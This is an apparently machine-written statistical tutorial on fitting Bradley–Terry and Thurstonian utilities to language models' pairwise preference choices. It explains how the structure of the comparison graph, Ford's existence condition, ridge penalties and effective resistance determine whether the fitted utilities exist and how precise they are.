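# Choosing Which Pairs to Compare When Fitting Utilities to Language Model Choices

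## Fitting utilities from choices and the cost of asking about every pair

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually answer when asked which of two things it would prefer. To measure a model's preferences, researchers write descriptions of possible states of the world, called outcomes, and ask the model to choose between them two at a time. They then fit a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that differences between utilities predict the model's choices. The statistical methods date from the 1920s, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone was scaling people's judgments and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo was rating tournament players. A few hundred outcomes form more pairs than most researchers can practically ask about, so they ask about a sample, and the quality of the utilities depends on which pairs the sample contains.

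### From answers to a choice probability

Several later studies follow the approach in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a list of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt contains two outcomes labelled Option A and Option B, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, so the model cannot declare a tie.

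One reply is weak evidence because a language model normally samples its replies and may answer the same question differently the next time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore collected 20 responses for each pair they queried, ten with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed. Suppose the model picks the kayak over a coffee mug nine times when the kayak is Option A and seven times when it is Option B. The estimated probability of choosing the kayak is then 16/20, or 0.8. This estimate is coarse because it can change only in steps of 0.05, and its standard error is about 0.09 if the responses are independent.

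The reversed order is included because models sometimes respond to the letter rather than the outcome. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose consistently when the amount was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a probability of one half, and utilities fitted to averaged data predicted unseen choices much better across a wide range of models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models express indifference by always answering "A". But averaging would also be expected to improve the fit if it only cancelled a habit of favouring one letter, so the result is stronger evidence for averaging than for their interpretation.

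Researchers can also get a probability from the scores a model computes for every candidate token (a word or part of a word) before it emits one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when the whole answer is one token, the differences between these scores determine the preference ranking. A researcher who can read the scores needs one pass for each order of the two options instead of ten samples.

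### Two choice models

If the kayak beats the mug 80% of the time, a ranking with the kayak on top leaves out the other 20%. Random utility models account for those choices by giving each outcome a new noisy value every time the question is asked. The outcome with the larger value wins. The idea goes back to Thurstone, who argued in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an observer reacts to each stimulus through some inner process. He called it the "discriminal process" and deliberately left its nature open.

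In the Thurstonian model the value of outcome $o$ is a normal variable with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The mean is what researchers usually report as the utility. If the values of two outcomes $x$ and $y$ are independent, their difference is normal too, and the probability of choosing $x$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}.$$

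Here $d$ is the gap between the means, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If two outcomes have means that differ by 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 92% of the time. If one of the standard deviations rises to 2 with the means unchanged, that falls to 69%. A large variance therefore means that the model answers erratically when comparing that outcome with any other.

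The independence assumption drops a term from Thurstone's complete law, which he set out in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, for the correlation between the two values. That correlation might matter here. If something in the sampling briefly makes money look more attractive, it probably raises the values of $5,000 and $10,000 together, and the choice between them will be more consistent than the formula above predicts.

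Some studies simplify further by giving every outcome the same variance, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes $\sigma = 1$ for every item in a bank of 500, so it fits only the 500 means.

The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variances at all. With utilities $u_x$ and $u_y$,

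$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{e^{u_x}+e^{u_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}.$$

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ equals $u_x - u_y$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this is also a random utility model, with noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) instead of a normal distribution. Terms are easy to add to the formula. For example, the LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranks the values of several language models this way and adds a term for questions whose wording favours one side.

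Both models let a researcher predict choices between pairs that were never compared. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ 80% of the time and $y$ beats $z$ 80% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, 4 times 4, so $x$ should beat $z$ with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The Thurstonian model with equal variances gives 95%. Over three such steps the predictions are 98.5% and 99.4%, so Bradley–Terry predicts more than twice as many upsets. For most purposes, which of these two formulas a researcher uses matters less than whether each outcome is allowed its own variance.

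### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The utilities have to be inferred from the observed answers. Maximum likelihood fitting does this by finding the utilities that make those answers most probable. In the earlier example, the kayak was chosen over the mug 16 times out of 20. Under Bradley–Terry, a utility gap of 1.39 gives the kayak a choice probability of 0.8 and makes those answers about 47 times as probable as a gap of zero would. A gap of 3 is too large because it makes four choices of the mug very unlikely, and the answers are about 19 times less probable than under a gap of 1.39.

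With one pair the fit can match the data exactly. With many pairs the same utility has to serve in several comparisons at once, and the fit becomes a compromise. If $n_{xy}$ is the number of responses for a pair and $k_{xy}$ the number that chose $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{\{x,y\}} \Big[k_{xy}\log P(x \succ y) + (n_{xy}-k_{xy})\log P(y \succ x)\Big],$$

summed over the pairs that the researcher queried. A pair nobody queried adds nothing to the sum. It gets a prediction only because its two outcomes also appear in other pairs. No formula gives the best utilities directly in general, so a computer adjusts them step by step. For Bradley–Terry the end point has a simple description: each outcome's predicted number of wins over its queried pairs equals the number it really had. Fang and colleagues note that the model is a form of logistic regression, in which each comparison is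 a row with +1 for one outcome and −1 for the other, so standard statistical software can fit it.

Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting utilities of the assumed kind, but even those may fit the choices poorly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption on seven models and four sets of 50 items. If noise of the same kind affects every item, then whenever $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, $x$ must beat $z$ at least as often as $x$ beats $y$ and at least as often as $y$ beats $z$. The models broke this rule by more than sampling error allows in nearly every case, even with the prompt wording and option order held fixed. Breaking the rule doesn't by itself rule out a Thurstonian model with separate variances, since one item with a high variance can cause a violation even when every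 majority choice agrees with the order of the means. But some of the violations were cycles, which no set of means can reproduce, whatever the variances. In a set of driving dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Comparison graphs

The queried pairs can be drawn as a network. For example, a kayak, a mug, a horse, $5,000 and the discovery of a new particle could be five points around a circle, with a line between two points if the researcher has asked about that pair. The drawing is called the comparison graph, and each line is an edge.

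If the researcher compares each outcome with its neighbours on the circle, the graph is a ring of five edges. Every outcome has degree 2, because the researcher has compared it with two others. If the researcher also compares the kayak with the horse, the graph has six edges, the kayak and the horse have degree 3, and the other three outcomes still have degree 2. Since every edge has two ends, the degrees add up to twice the number of edges, here 12.

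Asking about the kayak and the mug 20 times adds only one edge to the graph. The 19 repeats, in either order of the options, sharpen the estimate of one choice probability but don't change either outcome's degree, because they don't compare it with anything new. Six edges with 20 responses each make 120 responses, and a study that reports only that total doesn't tell the reader how many pairs it compared.

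Four pairs in the drawing have no line, including the kayak and the $5,000. The fit can still predict the choice between these two because the researcher compared each with the horse, and longer routes around the ring also connect them. With all ten lines, the graph is complete and every outcome has degree 4. Fang and colleagues compare this case to a round-robin tournament, where everyone plays everyone.

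### What every pair would cost

$N$ outcomes form $N(N-1)/2$ unordered pairs. The table shows the total number of responses needed at 20 per pair, alongside the number of parameters in a Thurstonian model with a mean and a variance for each outcome.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Responses at 20 per pair | Parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4,950 | 99,000 | 200 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 2,495,000 | 1,000 |
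| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,990,000 | 2,000 |

Ten times as many outcomes require about a hundred times as many responses but have only ten times as many parameters. Adding one outcome to a set of 500 creates 500 new pairs, which require 10,000 new responses to estimate two more parameters.

These counts are for one fit to one model. Mazeika and colleagues studied 23 models, and comparing every pair for all of them would have taken over 57 million responses. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits utilities to 6,000 tasks, separately for a model's default assistant and for six personas. Those tasks form almost 18 million pairs, so at 20 responses per pair the seven fits would need about 2.5 billion responses. For one model and 500 outcomes, reading token scores instead of sampling would cut the count by a factor of ten, to 249,500 passes, but it would still grow with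 the square of the number of outcomes.

Asking about every pair is practical for short lists. Chawla and colleagues did it with 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. They used four wordings and both orders, so a single sample of each condition took 9,800 queries. The complete data let them check whether one scale fits at all. Studies with hundreds of outcomes instead query a small share of the pairs and rely on the choice model to predict the rest. Fang and colleagues point out that the choice probabilities of $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ free values, which Bradley–Terry reduces to $n-1$. For 500 outcomes, this reduces 124,750 values to 499, so most of the pairs are redundant if the model is accurate.

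### What a study needs the utilities for

How many pairs are enough depends on how the researcher will use the fit. The least demanding use is predicting which of two outcomes the model will choose. Mazeika and colleagues test this on held-out pairs, which they didn't use in the fit, and count a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher utility. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. This accuracy depends only on the order of the utilities, so multiplying every gap between them by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the predicted probabilities would become far too confident. A researcher who needs accurate probabilities has to score the probabilities directly, as Chawla and colleagues do with the mean squared error on held-out pairs.

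Some experiments need only a coarse ordering of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models do better work when winning a competition would fund an outcome they prefer. The main comparison is between outcomes from the upper and lower thirds of each model's ranking, after checking that held-out accuracy exceeds 0.85. Swapping two neighbouring outcomes within the same third does not affect this comparison. A claim about a model's ten favourite outcomes is much more sensitive to such errors, because it depends on the order of outcomes with similar utilities near the cut-off.

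Other measures use the sizes of the gaps between utilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons, then uses the fit to compute how far choice probabilities lie from one half, on average, across all 124,750 pairs. At least nine tenths of those pairs were never compared, so their probabilities are predictions of the fitted model. If the fit gets the order right but makes the gaps too wide, the language model will look more decisive than it is. Comparing gaps across fits also takes care, because utilities have no natural zero or unit.

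Trade-off ratios ask the most of the data. To find how many units of one good a model would exchange for another, Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$" and then draw a curve through them, $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$. The exchange rate comes from setting two such curves equal. If both goods have the same slope $a$, the number of units of $Y$ that match one unit of $X$ is

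$$\exp\left(\frac{b_X-b_Y}{a}\right).$$

The exponential magnifies small errors, and a shallow slope magnifies them more. With $a = 0.5$, an error of 0.1 in the gap between the curves changes the ratio by a factor of 1.2. With $a = 0.1$, the same error changes it by a factor of 2.7. The best-known figure from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, is a ratio of this kind. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a tenfold ratio corresponds to choosing one Japanese life over one American life 76% of the time if the slope is 0.5, but only 56% of the time if it is 0.1. These slopes are illustrations, but they show that a large ratio can rest on a preference too weak to distinguish from a coin toss with 20 responses to one pair.

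## Which sets of pairs determine the utilities

An exchange rate such as ten lives for one is calculated from the differences between fitted utilities. Some samples of pairs don't determine these differences at all, even with more responses to the same pairs.

### Groups that nobody compared

Suppose a researcher studies three gifts (a horse, a kayak and a mug) and three events (a 10% fall in global poverty, the discovery of a new species and an athletic world record). The researcher compares gifts only with gifts and events only with events, six pairs in all. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the horse a utility of 1.0, the kayak 0.2 and the mug −1.2. It gives the fall in poverty 1.5, the new species 0 and the record −1.5. With these utilities, the model would choose the kayak over the new species 55% of the time.

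Adding 3 to the utilities of all three events leaves every gap that the researcher measured unchanged, so the observed answers are exactly as probable as before. But the predicted chance of choosing the kayak over the new species drops to 6%. Subtracting 3 instead raises it to 96%. The answers fit all three predictions equally well, and no number of further responses to the same six pairs would change that.

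Comparing one gift with one event is enough to place the two groups on the same scale. If the model picks the kayak over the new species 5 times out of 20, the best-fitting gap is −1.1, so the new species moves up to 1.3 and the other two events also move up by 1.3. All nine gaps between a gift and an event now have a value, but they all depend on the same 20 responses.

Even a connected graph determines the utilities only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every utility changes no gap. Researchers fix the constant by convention, either setting one outcome's utility to zero or making the utilities sum to zero. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to use the second convention because it gives the estimates the smallest variance. A connected graph of $N$ outcomes determines $N-1$ independent gaps, and each additional separate group reduces that number by one. The six outcomes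 above formed two groups, so they had four determined gaps instead of five.

Fitting software may not warn the researcher about this. Under either choice model, each response moves the utilities of the two outcomes by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a plain gradient method that starts every utility at zero keeps each group's total at zero. The resulting six utilities look ordinary, but they make the average gift worth exactly as much as the average event, which nothing in the answers supports. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether the graph is connected, and the check doesn't require any answers.

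### Ford's condition

Suppose the model had instead chosen the new species over the kayak all 20 times. The graph would still be connected, but no finite utilities would fit the answers best. Those 20 answers have a probability of 0.38 if the gap between the two outcomes is 3, 0.87 if it is 5, and 0.999 if it is 10. The probability keeps rising as the gap widens, so maximum likelihood puts the events infinitely far above the gifts.

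L. R. Ford Jr. found the exact condition for avoiding this in 1957, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Zermelo with it. However the outcomes are split into two groups, each group must contain an outcome that has beaten some outcome in the other group at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if the language model has ever chosen $x$ over $y$. The Bradley–Terry model has a unique finite maximum likelihood estimate exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any outcome to any other.

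If the options can be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them, raising all of that group's utilities together makes those answers more probable and doesn't change the probability of the others, so the fit raises those utilities without limit. If the condition holds, moving the utilities of the two groups in any split far apart makes at least one observed win by the lower group almost impossible, so the likelihood is highest at finite utilities. The log-likelihood also curves downward in every direction that changes a gap between utilities, so only one set of gaps maximizes it.

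The simplest violation is an outcome that has won all its comparisons, because no other outcome has beaten it. Its utility goes to plus infinity, and the utility of an outcome that has lost every comparison goes to minus infinity. A violation can also occur between groups, even if no single outcome is unbeaten. If every event beats every gift 20 times out of 20, the gap between the groups is infinite, though the gaps within each group may be finite.

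A one-sided pair does not by itself prevent the choices from determining the utilities. The model can choose the horse over the mug 20 times out of 20, provided that it sometimes chooses the mug over the kayak and the kayak over the horse. This chain of choices from the mug back to the horse goes through pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, because those are the pairs that the model answers both ways. A sample with no such pairs is likely to violate the condition even if its graph is connected.

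Unlike connectivity, Ford's condition depends on the answers, so a researcher can check it only after collecting them. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a guarantee in advance by requiring something stronger: a connected graph in which both outcomes of every queried pair have won at least once. Let $L$ be the smallest number of responses to any queried pair and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest value of $e^{u}$ to the smallest. The probability of meeting the requirement is at least

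$$1 - N(N-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}.$$

For 500 outcomes where the best beats the worst 90% of the time ($\kappa = 9$), this bound passes 95% at 147 responses per pair. The bound is pessimistic because Ford's condition requires answers in both directions only on enough pairs to provide the routes. But $\kappa = 9$ is a very narrow range for a list that contains both mugs and asteroid impacts, and the number of responses needed per pair rises quickly as the range widens.

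Extra terms in the fitted model can also lack finite estimates. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) considers a term for home advantage, which works like a term for a language model's habit of favouring Option A. If the outcomes in one group are listed as Option A in every comparison with the other group and win them all, this term has no finite estimate. Asking every pair in both orders rules this case out.

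### Models that nearly always give the same answer

One-sided pairs are common with language models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, with ten responses per pair at the default sampling setting. All ten responses favoured the same scenario in 73.9% of pairs, 9.9% split five to five, and about one in six split some other way. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more decisive, which suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve.

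If a model always chooses the outcome that is higher in some fixed ranking, no finite utilities exist even if the researcher queries every pair, because the top half of the ranking never loses to the bottom half. The answers show only the order of the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reaches the same conclusion by considering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. As the temperature falls to zero, the choices reveal only the ranking of the options.

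Sparse sampling leaves many outcomes unbeaten or winless in this case. Suppose an outcome has degree $d$, meaning it is compared with $d$ randomly chosen opponents. It wins every comparison if it ranks highest of the $d+1$ outcomes involved, which on average happens with probability $1/(d+1)$, and it loses every comparison equally often. At degree 4, then, 40% of outcomes are either unbeaten or winless. At degree 50, about 4% are, or 20 outcomes out of 500. Real models answer some pairs both ways, which makes unbeaten and winless outcomes less common, but outcomes at the ends of the ranking may still be among them.

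A gradient method stops after a limited number of steps, so it returns a finite utility even when the best fit is infinite. For an unbeaten outcome, the utility grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so running the same program ten times as long adds about 2.3. Even when every best-fitting utility is finite, nearly unanimous answers give little information about the size of a gap. Autenrieth's lowest fitted utility is −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, and the next lowest is −6.89. Autenrieth suggests that training to reduce cultural bias may explain the extreme value. That scenario may well be the one GPT-5.1 likes least, but its distance from the next one is much less reliable than its rank. A pair with 20 wins out of 20 has the same problem. Such a run happens 5% of the time when the true probability is only 0.86, and it sets no upper limit on the gap.

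One way to get a decisive model to sometimes pick each option in a pair is to vary the wording. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) ran eight models at temperature 0 and measured a repeat reliability of 91.7% to 98.6%, so repeating the same question adds very little. But changing the story around the same dilemma changed the choice in 31% to 43% of the sets of five versions. Utilities fitted across such versions are more likely to be finite, but their scale then reflects the model's sensitivity to wording rather than randomness in its sampling.

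The other way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer tokens. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.999, this can count as 0.999 of a win for one outcome and 0.001 of a win for the other. Both outcomes then get part of a win in every queried pair, so any connected graph satisfies Ford's condition. The gaps between utilities can still be very large, but they depend on the model's probabilities rather than on when the fitting program stopped.

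### What a penalty or a prior adds

The usual remedy for infinite estimates is a ridge penalty, which subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_o u_o^2$ from the logarithm of the likelihood. As the utilities move away from zero, the penalty grows without limit while the gain in likelihood levels off, so the best utilities are always finite. Fang and colleagues point out that this is the same as finding the most probable utilities under a prior distribution. For the ridge penalty, the prior is normal with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Chawla and colleagues use a normal prior on scores that sum to zero, which also removes the arbitrary shift.

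The drawback is clearest for an outcome that has won all 20 comparisons against a single opponent whose utility is fixed at 0.

| $\lambda$ | Standard deviation of the prior | Fitted utility | Predicted chance of winning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The data are the same in each row, so the whole difference comes from the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. This choice hardly affects predictions of which outcome the model will choose, but it can change an exchange rate a lot. If this gap went into the formula with a slope of 0.5, moving from the first row to the second would multiply the ratio by more than 30. A study that reports trade-offs involving outcomes near the ends of its scale should therefore also report its penalty and how the results change when the penalty changes.

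A penalty also hides the fact that a graph is disconnected. The responses within a group determine only the differences between its utilities, and the penalty is smallest when those utilities average zero, so the gifts and the events would again have the same average utility. The same problem arises in proofs of error bounds. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume a known limit on the size of the utilities because without one, the worst-case error of any estimator is unbounded.

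*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* instead modifies the win counts by a small number $\varepsilon$. If the researcher adds $\varepsilon$ to both sides of a 20–0 pair, the fitted gap is $\ln((20+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 3.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 7.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ is as arbitrary as the choice of $\lambda$.

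A researcher can also leave an infinite gap without a number. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a graph-theory procedure for data in which only some estimates exist. In Whelan's summary, the method finds which ratios of ratings are zero, infinite or unconstrained and calculates only the rest. Outcomes that can reach each other by following arrows have finite gaps. If arrows lead from one set of outcomes to another but never back, the first set is infinitely far above the second. If no route leads either way, the answers don't determine the gap. For a very decisive model, the result would be a ranking of clusters with utilities inside each cluster, which may describe the evidence better than a single scale.

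### Separate variances need more pairs

A Thurstonian model with separate variances has $2N$ parameters, but two can be fixed arbitrarily, which leaves $2N-2$ free parameters, or 998 for 500 outcomes. Choice probabilities don't change if we add a constant to every mean or double every mean and standard deviation, because they depend only on the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. With one shared variance, which *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets to 1 because the scale is arbitrary, only $N-1$ free parameters remain.

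Each queried pair provides only one choice probability, however often the researcher repeats the question. A study therefore needs at least 998 different pairs to determine 998 free parameters, which gives an average degree of $4 - 4/N$, or just under 4. Three outcomes have only three pairs but four free parameters, so separate variances can't be determined, and four outcomes would need all six pairs. With too few pairs, a range of means and variances fits the answers equally well.

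It also matters which outcomes are paired. Suppose outcome $x$ is compared with only one other outcome, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $x$ wins 80% of the time. Three fits for $x$ reproduce this result equally well: a mean of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean of 1.19 with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 2.66 with a standard deviation of 3. Against a third outcome with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, however, $x$ would win 17%, 28% and 58% of the time under these fits. More responses to the original pair can't separate the mean of $x$ from its variance.

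The same count applies to any group of $m$ outcomes that excludes at least one outcome. The group has $2m$ unknowns, so at least $2m$ queried pairs must involve its members. If two outcomes of degree 2 are compared with each other, only three pairs involve them, one fewer than the required four.

Ford's condition is still necessary in this model, but it is no longer sufficient, because a variance can also become infinite. If an outcome is chosen in 10 of 20 comparisons with every opponent, including very good and very bad ones, the fit keeps improving as the outcome's variance grows, and the fitted probabilities match the observed ones only in the limit. This can happen when a language model answers "A" in both orders whenever a certain outcome appears. A study with few pairs per outcome can avoid infinite variances by giving all outcomes the same variance, but this assumes that the language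 model is equally erratic about each of them.

### When a random sample of pairs connects

Researchers often draw pairs at random, and the number they need depends on how they draw them. If they pick pairs independently until the average degree is $c$, the number of opponents each outcome has approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $c$. Each outcome then has a chance of about $e^{-c}$ of having no opponent, so the expected number of such outcomes among the $N$ outcomes is about $Ne^{-c}$. This equals 1 when $c = \ln N$. Near that point, outcomes with no opponent are almost the only reason a graph is not connected, so the chance that it is connected is about $e^{-Ne^{-c}}$. Fang and colleagues give the same threshold as a probability of $(\ln N)/N$ for including each pair. For 500 outcomes, the threshold is an average degree of 6.2, or about 1,550 pairs.

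| Average degree | Pairs | Expected outcomes with no opponent | Expected outcomes with one opponent | Chance of a connected graph |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1,000 | 9 | 37 | under 0.1% |
| 6.2 | 1,550 | 1 | 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 85% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 98% |

At the threshold, the graph is still more likely than not to be disconnected. About six other outcomes appear in only one pair, so a Thurstonian fit can't separate their means from their variances. An average degree of 10 makes both problems unlikely.

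A random regular graph needs fewer pairs than drawing pairs independently at random, because it gives every outcome the same number of opponents and so leaves none out. Robinson and Wormald (1994) proved in *Almost all regular graphs are hamiltonian* that for any fixed degree of 3 or more, the chance that such a graph contains a ring through all its points, and is therefore connected, approaches 1 as the graph grows. At degree 3, 500 outcomes need only 750 pairs. The most likely failure is that four outcomes are compared only with one another, which has a probability of about $0.07/N^2$, or 3 in 10 million. Degree 3 is still too low for fitting separate variances, since 750 pairs can't determine 998 parameters. Degree 4 gives 1,000 pairs, just above that minimum.

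Resampling items can disconnect a comparison graph that was connected. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* resamples its 500 items with replacement 1,000 times, each time refitting the utilities to the comparisons among the items drawn. Each draw misses about 37% of the items. If each item had only 6 opponents, a drawn item would lose all of them about 0.25% of the time. Since a draw includes about 316 distinct items, an average of 0.8 items per draw would have no comparisons left. The study has up to 50 opponents per item, so this risk is negligible.

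At degree 2 a regular graph behaves quite differently. A point with two edges can only be part of a ring, so the whole graph is a set of separate cycles. *Hopping Forcing Number in Random d-regular Graphs* (2024) gives the chance of a single cycle through all $N$ points as approximately

$$\frac{e^{3/4}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{N}}.$$

The chance that a random graph in which every point has degree 2 is a single ring equals the number of possible rings, $(N-1)!/2$, divided by the number of such graphs, which is about $\sqrt{2}\,e^{-3/4}(N/e)^N$. For 500 outcomes the chance is 8%. These graphs typically have about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$ cycles, or about three for 500 outcomes, so a fit to those pairs alone would leave two offsets between groups undetermined. Some active selection procedures start from a degree-2 graph and rely on later pairs to join the cycles.

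Researchers can guarantee a single ring by shuffling the outcomes and comparing each with the next, and the last with the first. *Maximum edge overlap between independent random regular graphs* (2026) uses a construction that extends this to higher degrees. It starts with a random ring through all the points and adds a random regular graph of degree $d-2$ that shares no edge with the ring. The resulting graph is always connected, and every point has degree $d$.

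## How the shape of the comparison graph affects the error

Comparing 500 outcomes in a single ring is enough to estimate every utility gap, but most of the estimates are imprecise. Estimating the gap between outcomes on opposite sides of the ring requires adding up 250 measured gaps, each with its own error. The same number of responses spread over a random regular graph gives much more precise utilities, because many short routes connect any two outcomes. A researcher can estimate the size of this difference before collecting any responses.

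### How much one response tells

Suppose the language model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $p$, which under Bradley–Terry depends only on the gap $g = u_x - u_y$. Let $k$ be 1 if it picks $x$ and 0 if it picks $y$. The log-likelihood of the response is $k \log p + (1-k)\log(1-p)$. Since $p$ changes with $g$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to $k - p$. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope, and $k$ is a coin toss with probability $p$, so

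$$I(g) = p(1-p).$$

The information is highest, at 0.25, when the model is evenly split. It falls to 0.16 at $p = 0.8$ and to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so about 25 responses to a 99% pair give as much information as one response to an even pair.

The same calculation for the Thurstonian model, with the variances known, gives

$$I(d) = \frac{\varphi(d/s)^2}{s^2\,P(1-P)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $P = \Phi(d/s)$. This also peaks at an even split, with a value of $2/(\pi s^2)$, but it falls more slowly. A 99% pair has 11% of the information of an even pair, compared with 4% under Bradley–Terry.

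Estimating separate variances calls for different pairs. If two outcomes have the same mean, the model picks each half the time regardless of their variances, so its answers provide no information about the variances. A response is most informative about $s$ when one outcome wins about 94% of the time.

### Adding up the responses

If the researcher asks about a pair $n_{xy}$ times, the pair has weight $w_{xy} = n_{xy}\,p_{xy}(1-p_{xy})$. The information about all the utilities together is a matrix with one row and one column per outcome. Each pair adds its weight to the diagonal entries of its two outcomes and subtracts it from the two entries where their rows and columns cross. For example, suppose the researcher asks 20 times about the horse and the kayak and 20 times about the kayak and the mug, and the model is nearly indifferent between all three. Each pair has weight 5, and the matrix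 is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 & 0 \\ -5 & 10 & -5 \\ 0 & -5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the weighted graph Laplacian. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) derives it from the second derivatives of the log-likelihood. Every row sums to zero because adding a constant to all the utilities changes no choice probability. A Thurstonian model with fixed variances gives a matrix of the same kind with different weights. Estimating separate variances adds rows and columns that don't have this form.

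With enough responses, the variance of a fitted gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_x - \hat u_y) \approx (e_x - e_y)^{\top} L^{\dagger} (e_x - e_y).$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector with 1 in position $x$ and 0 elsewhere, and $L^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $L$, which inverts $L$ on utilities that sum to zero.

### Variance as electrical resistance

The variance above equals the effective resistance between $x$ and $y$ in an electrical circuit where each queried pair is joined by a wire with resistance $1/w_{xy}$. Effective resistance is the voltage needed to push one unit of current from $x$ to $y$. Resistances add for wires in series, and conductances, which are the reciprocals of resistances, add for wires in parallel.

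In the example, each wire has resistance 0.2, so the gap between the horse and the mug has variance 0.4. If the researcher also asks about the horse and the mug 20 times, this adds a wire parallel to the old route. The conductances add up to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so the variance falls to 1/7.5, or about 0.13. The variance of the gap between the horse and the kayak also falls to about 0.13, from 0.2, although the researcher asked no more questions about that pair.

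Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, shows that the resistance is also the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can achieve. With enough responses, the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most this bound times a factor that depends on the widest gap queried and on a logarithm of $N$. Han and colleagues prove that for large, well-connected graphs, the error in an estimated gap, divided by the square root of the gap's resistance, approaches a standard normal distribution. This remains true if the researcher computes the weights from the fitted utilities, so the square root of the resistance can serve as a standard error.

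But the resistance measures only random error, and maximum likelihood estimates also have a bias that can be larger than the random error. Han and colleagues give an example with two hubs, each compared $n$ times with every one of the other $N-2$ outcomes. The hubs have utilities $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$, and the other outcomes have utility 0. The estimated gap between the hubs has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{(N-2)n}$ and a bias of $3/(4n)$. With 500 outcomes and 20 responses per pair, the standard error is 0.030 and the bias is 0.038. Both are small compared with the true gap of 1.39, but a confidence interval based on the standard error alone would miss the true gap far too often.

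### Ten outcomes and 90 responses

Suppose a researcher has ten outcomes that are nearly tied, so that every response has information 0.25, and can afford 90 responses.

In a chain, the researcher compares each outcome with the next. Each of the nine pairs gets 10 responses and has resistance 0.4. The estimated utility difference between outcomes $k$ steps apart has a variance of $0.4k$, which averages 1.47 over all 45 pairs and is 3.6 for the two ends.

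In a star, the researcher compares one central outcome with each of the others. The nine compared pairs again have resistance 0.4, but no two outcomes are more than two steps apart. The gap between the centre and any other outcome has variance 0.4, and every other gap has variance 0.8, so the average variance is 0.72.

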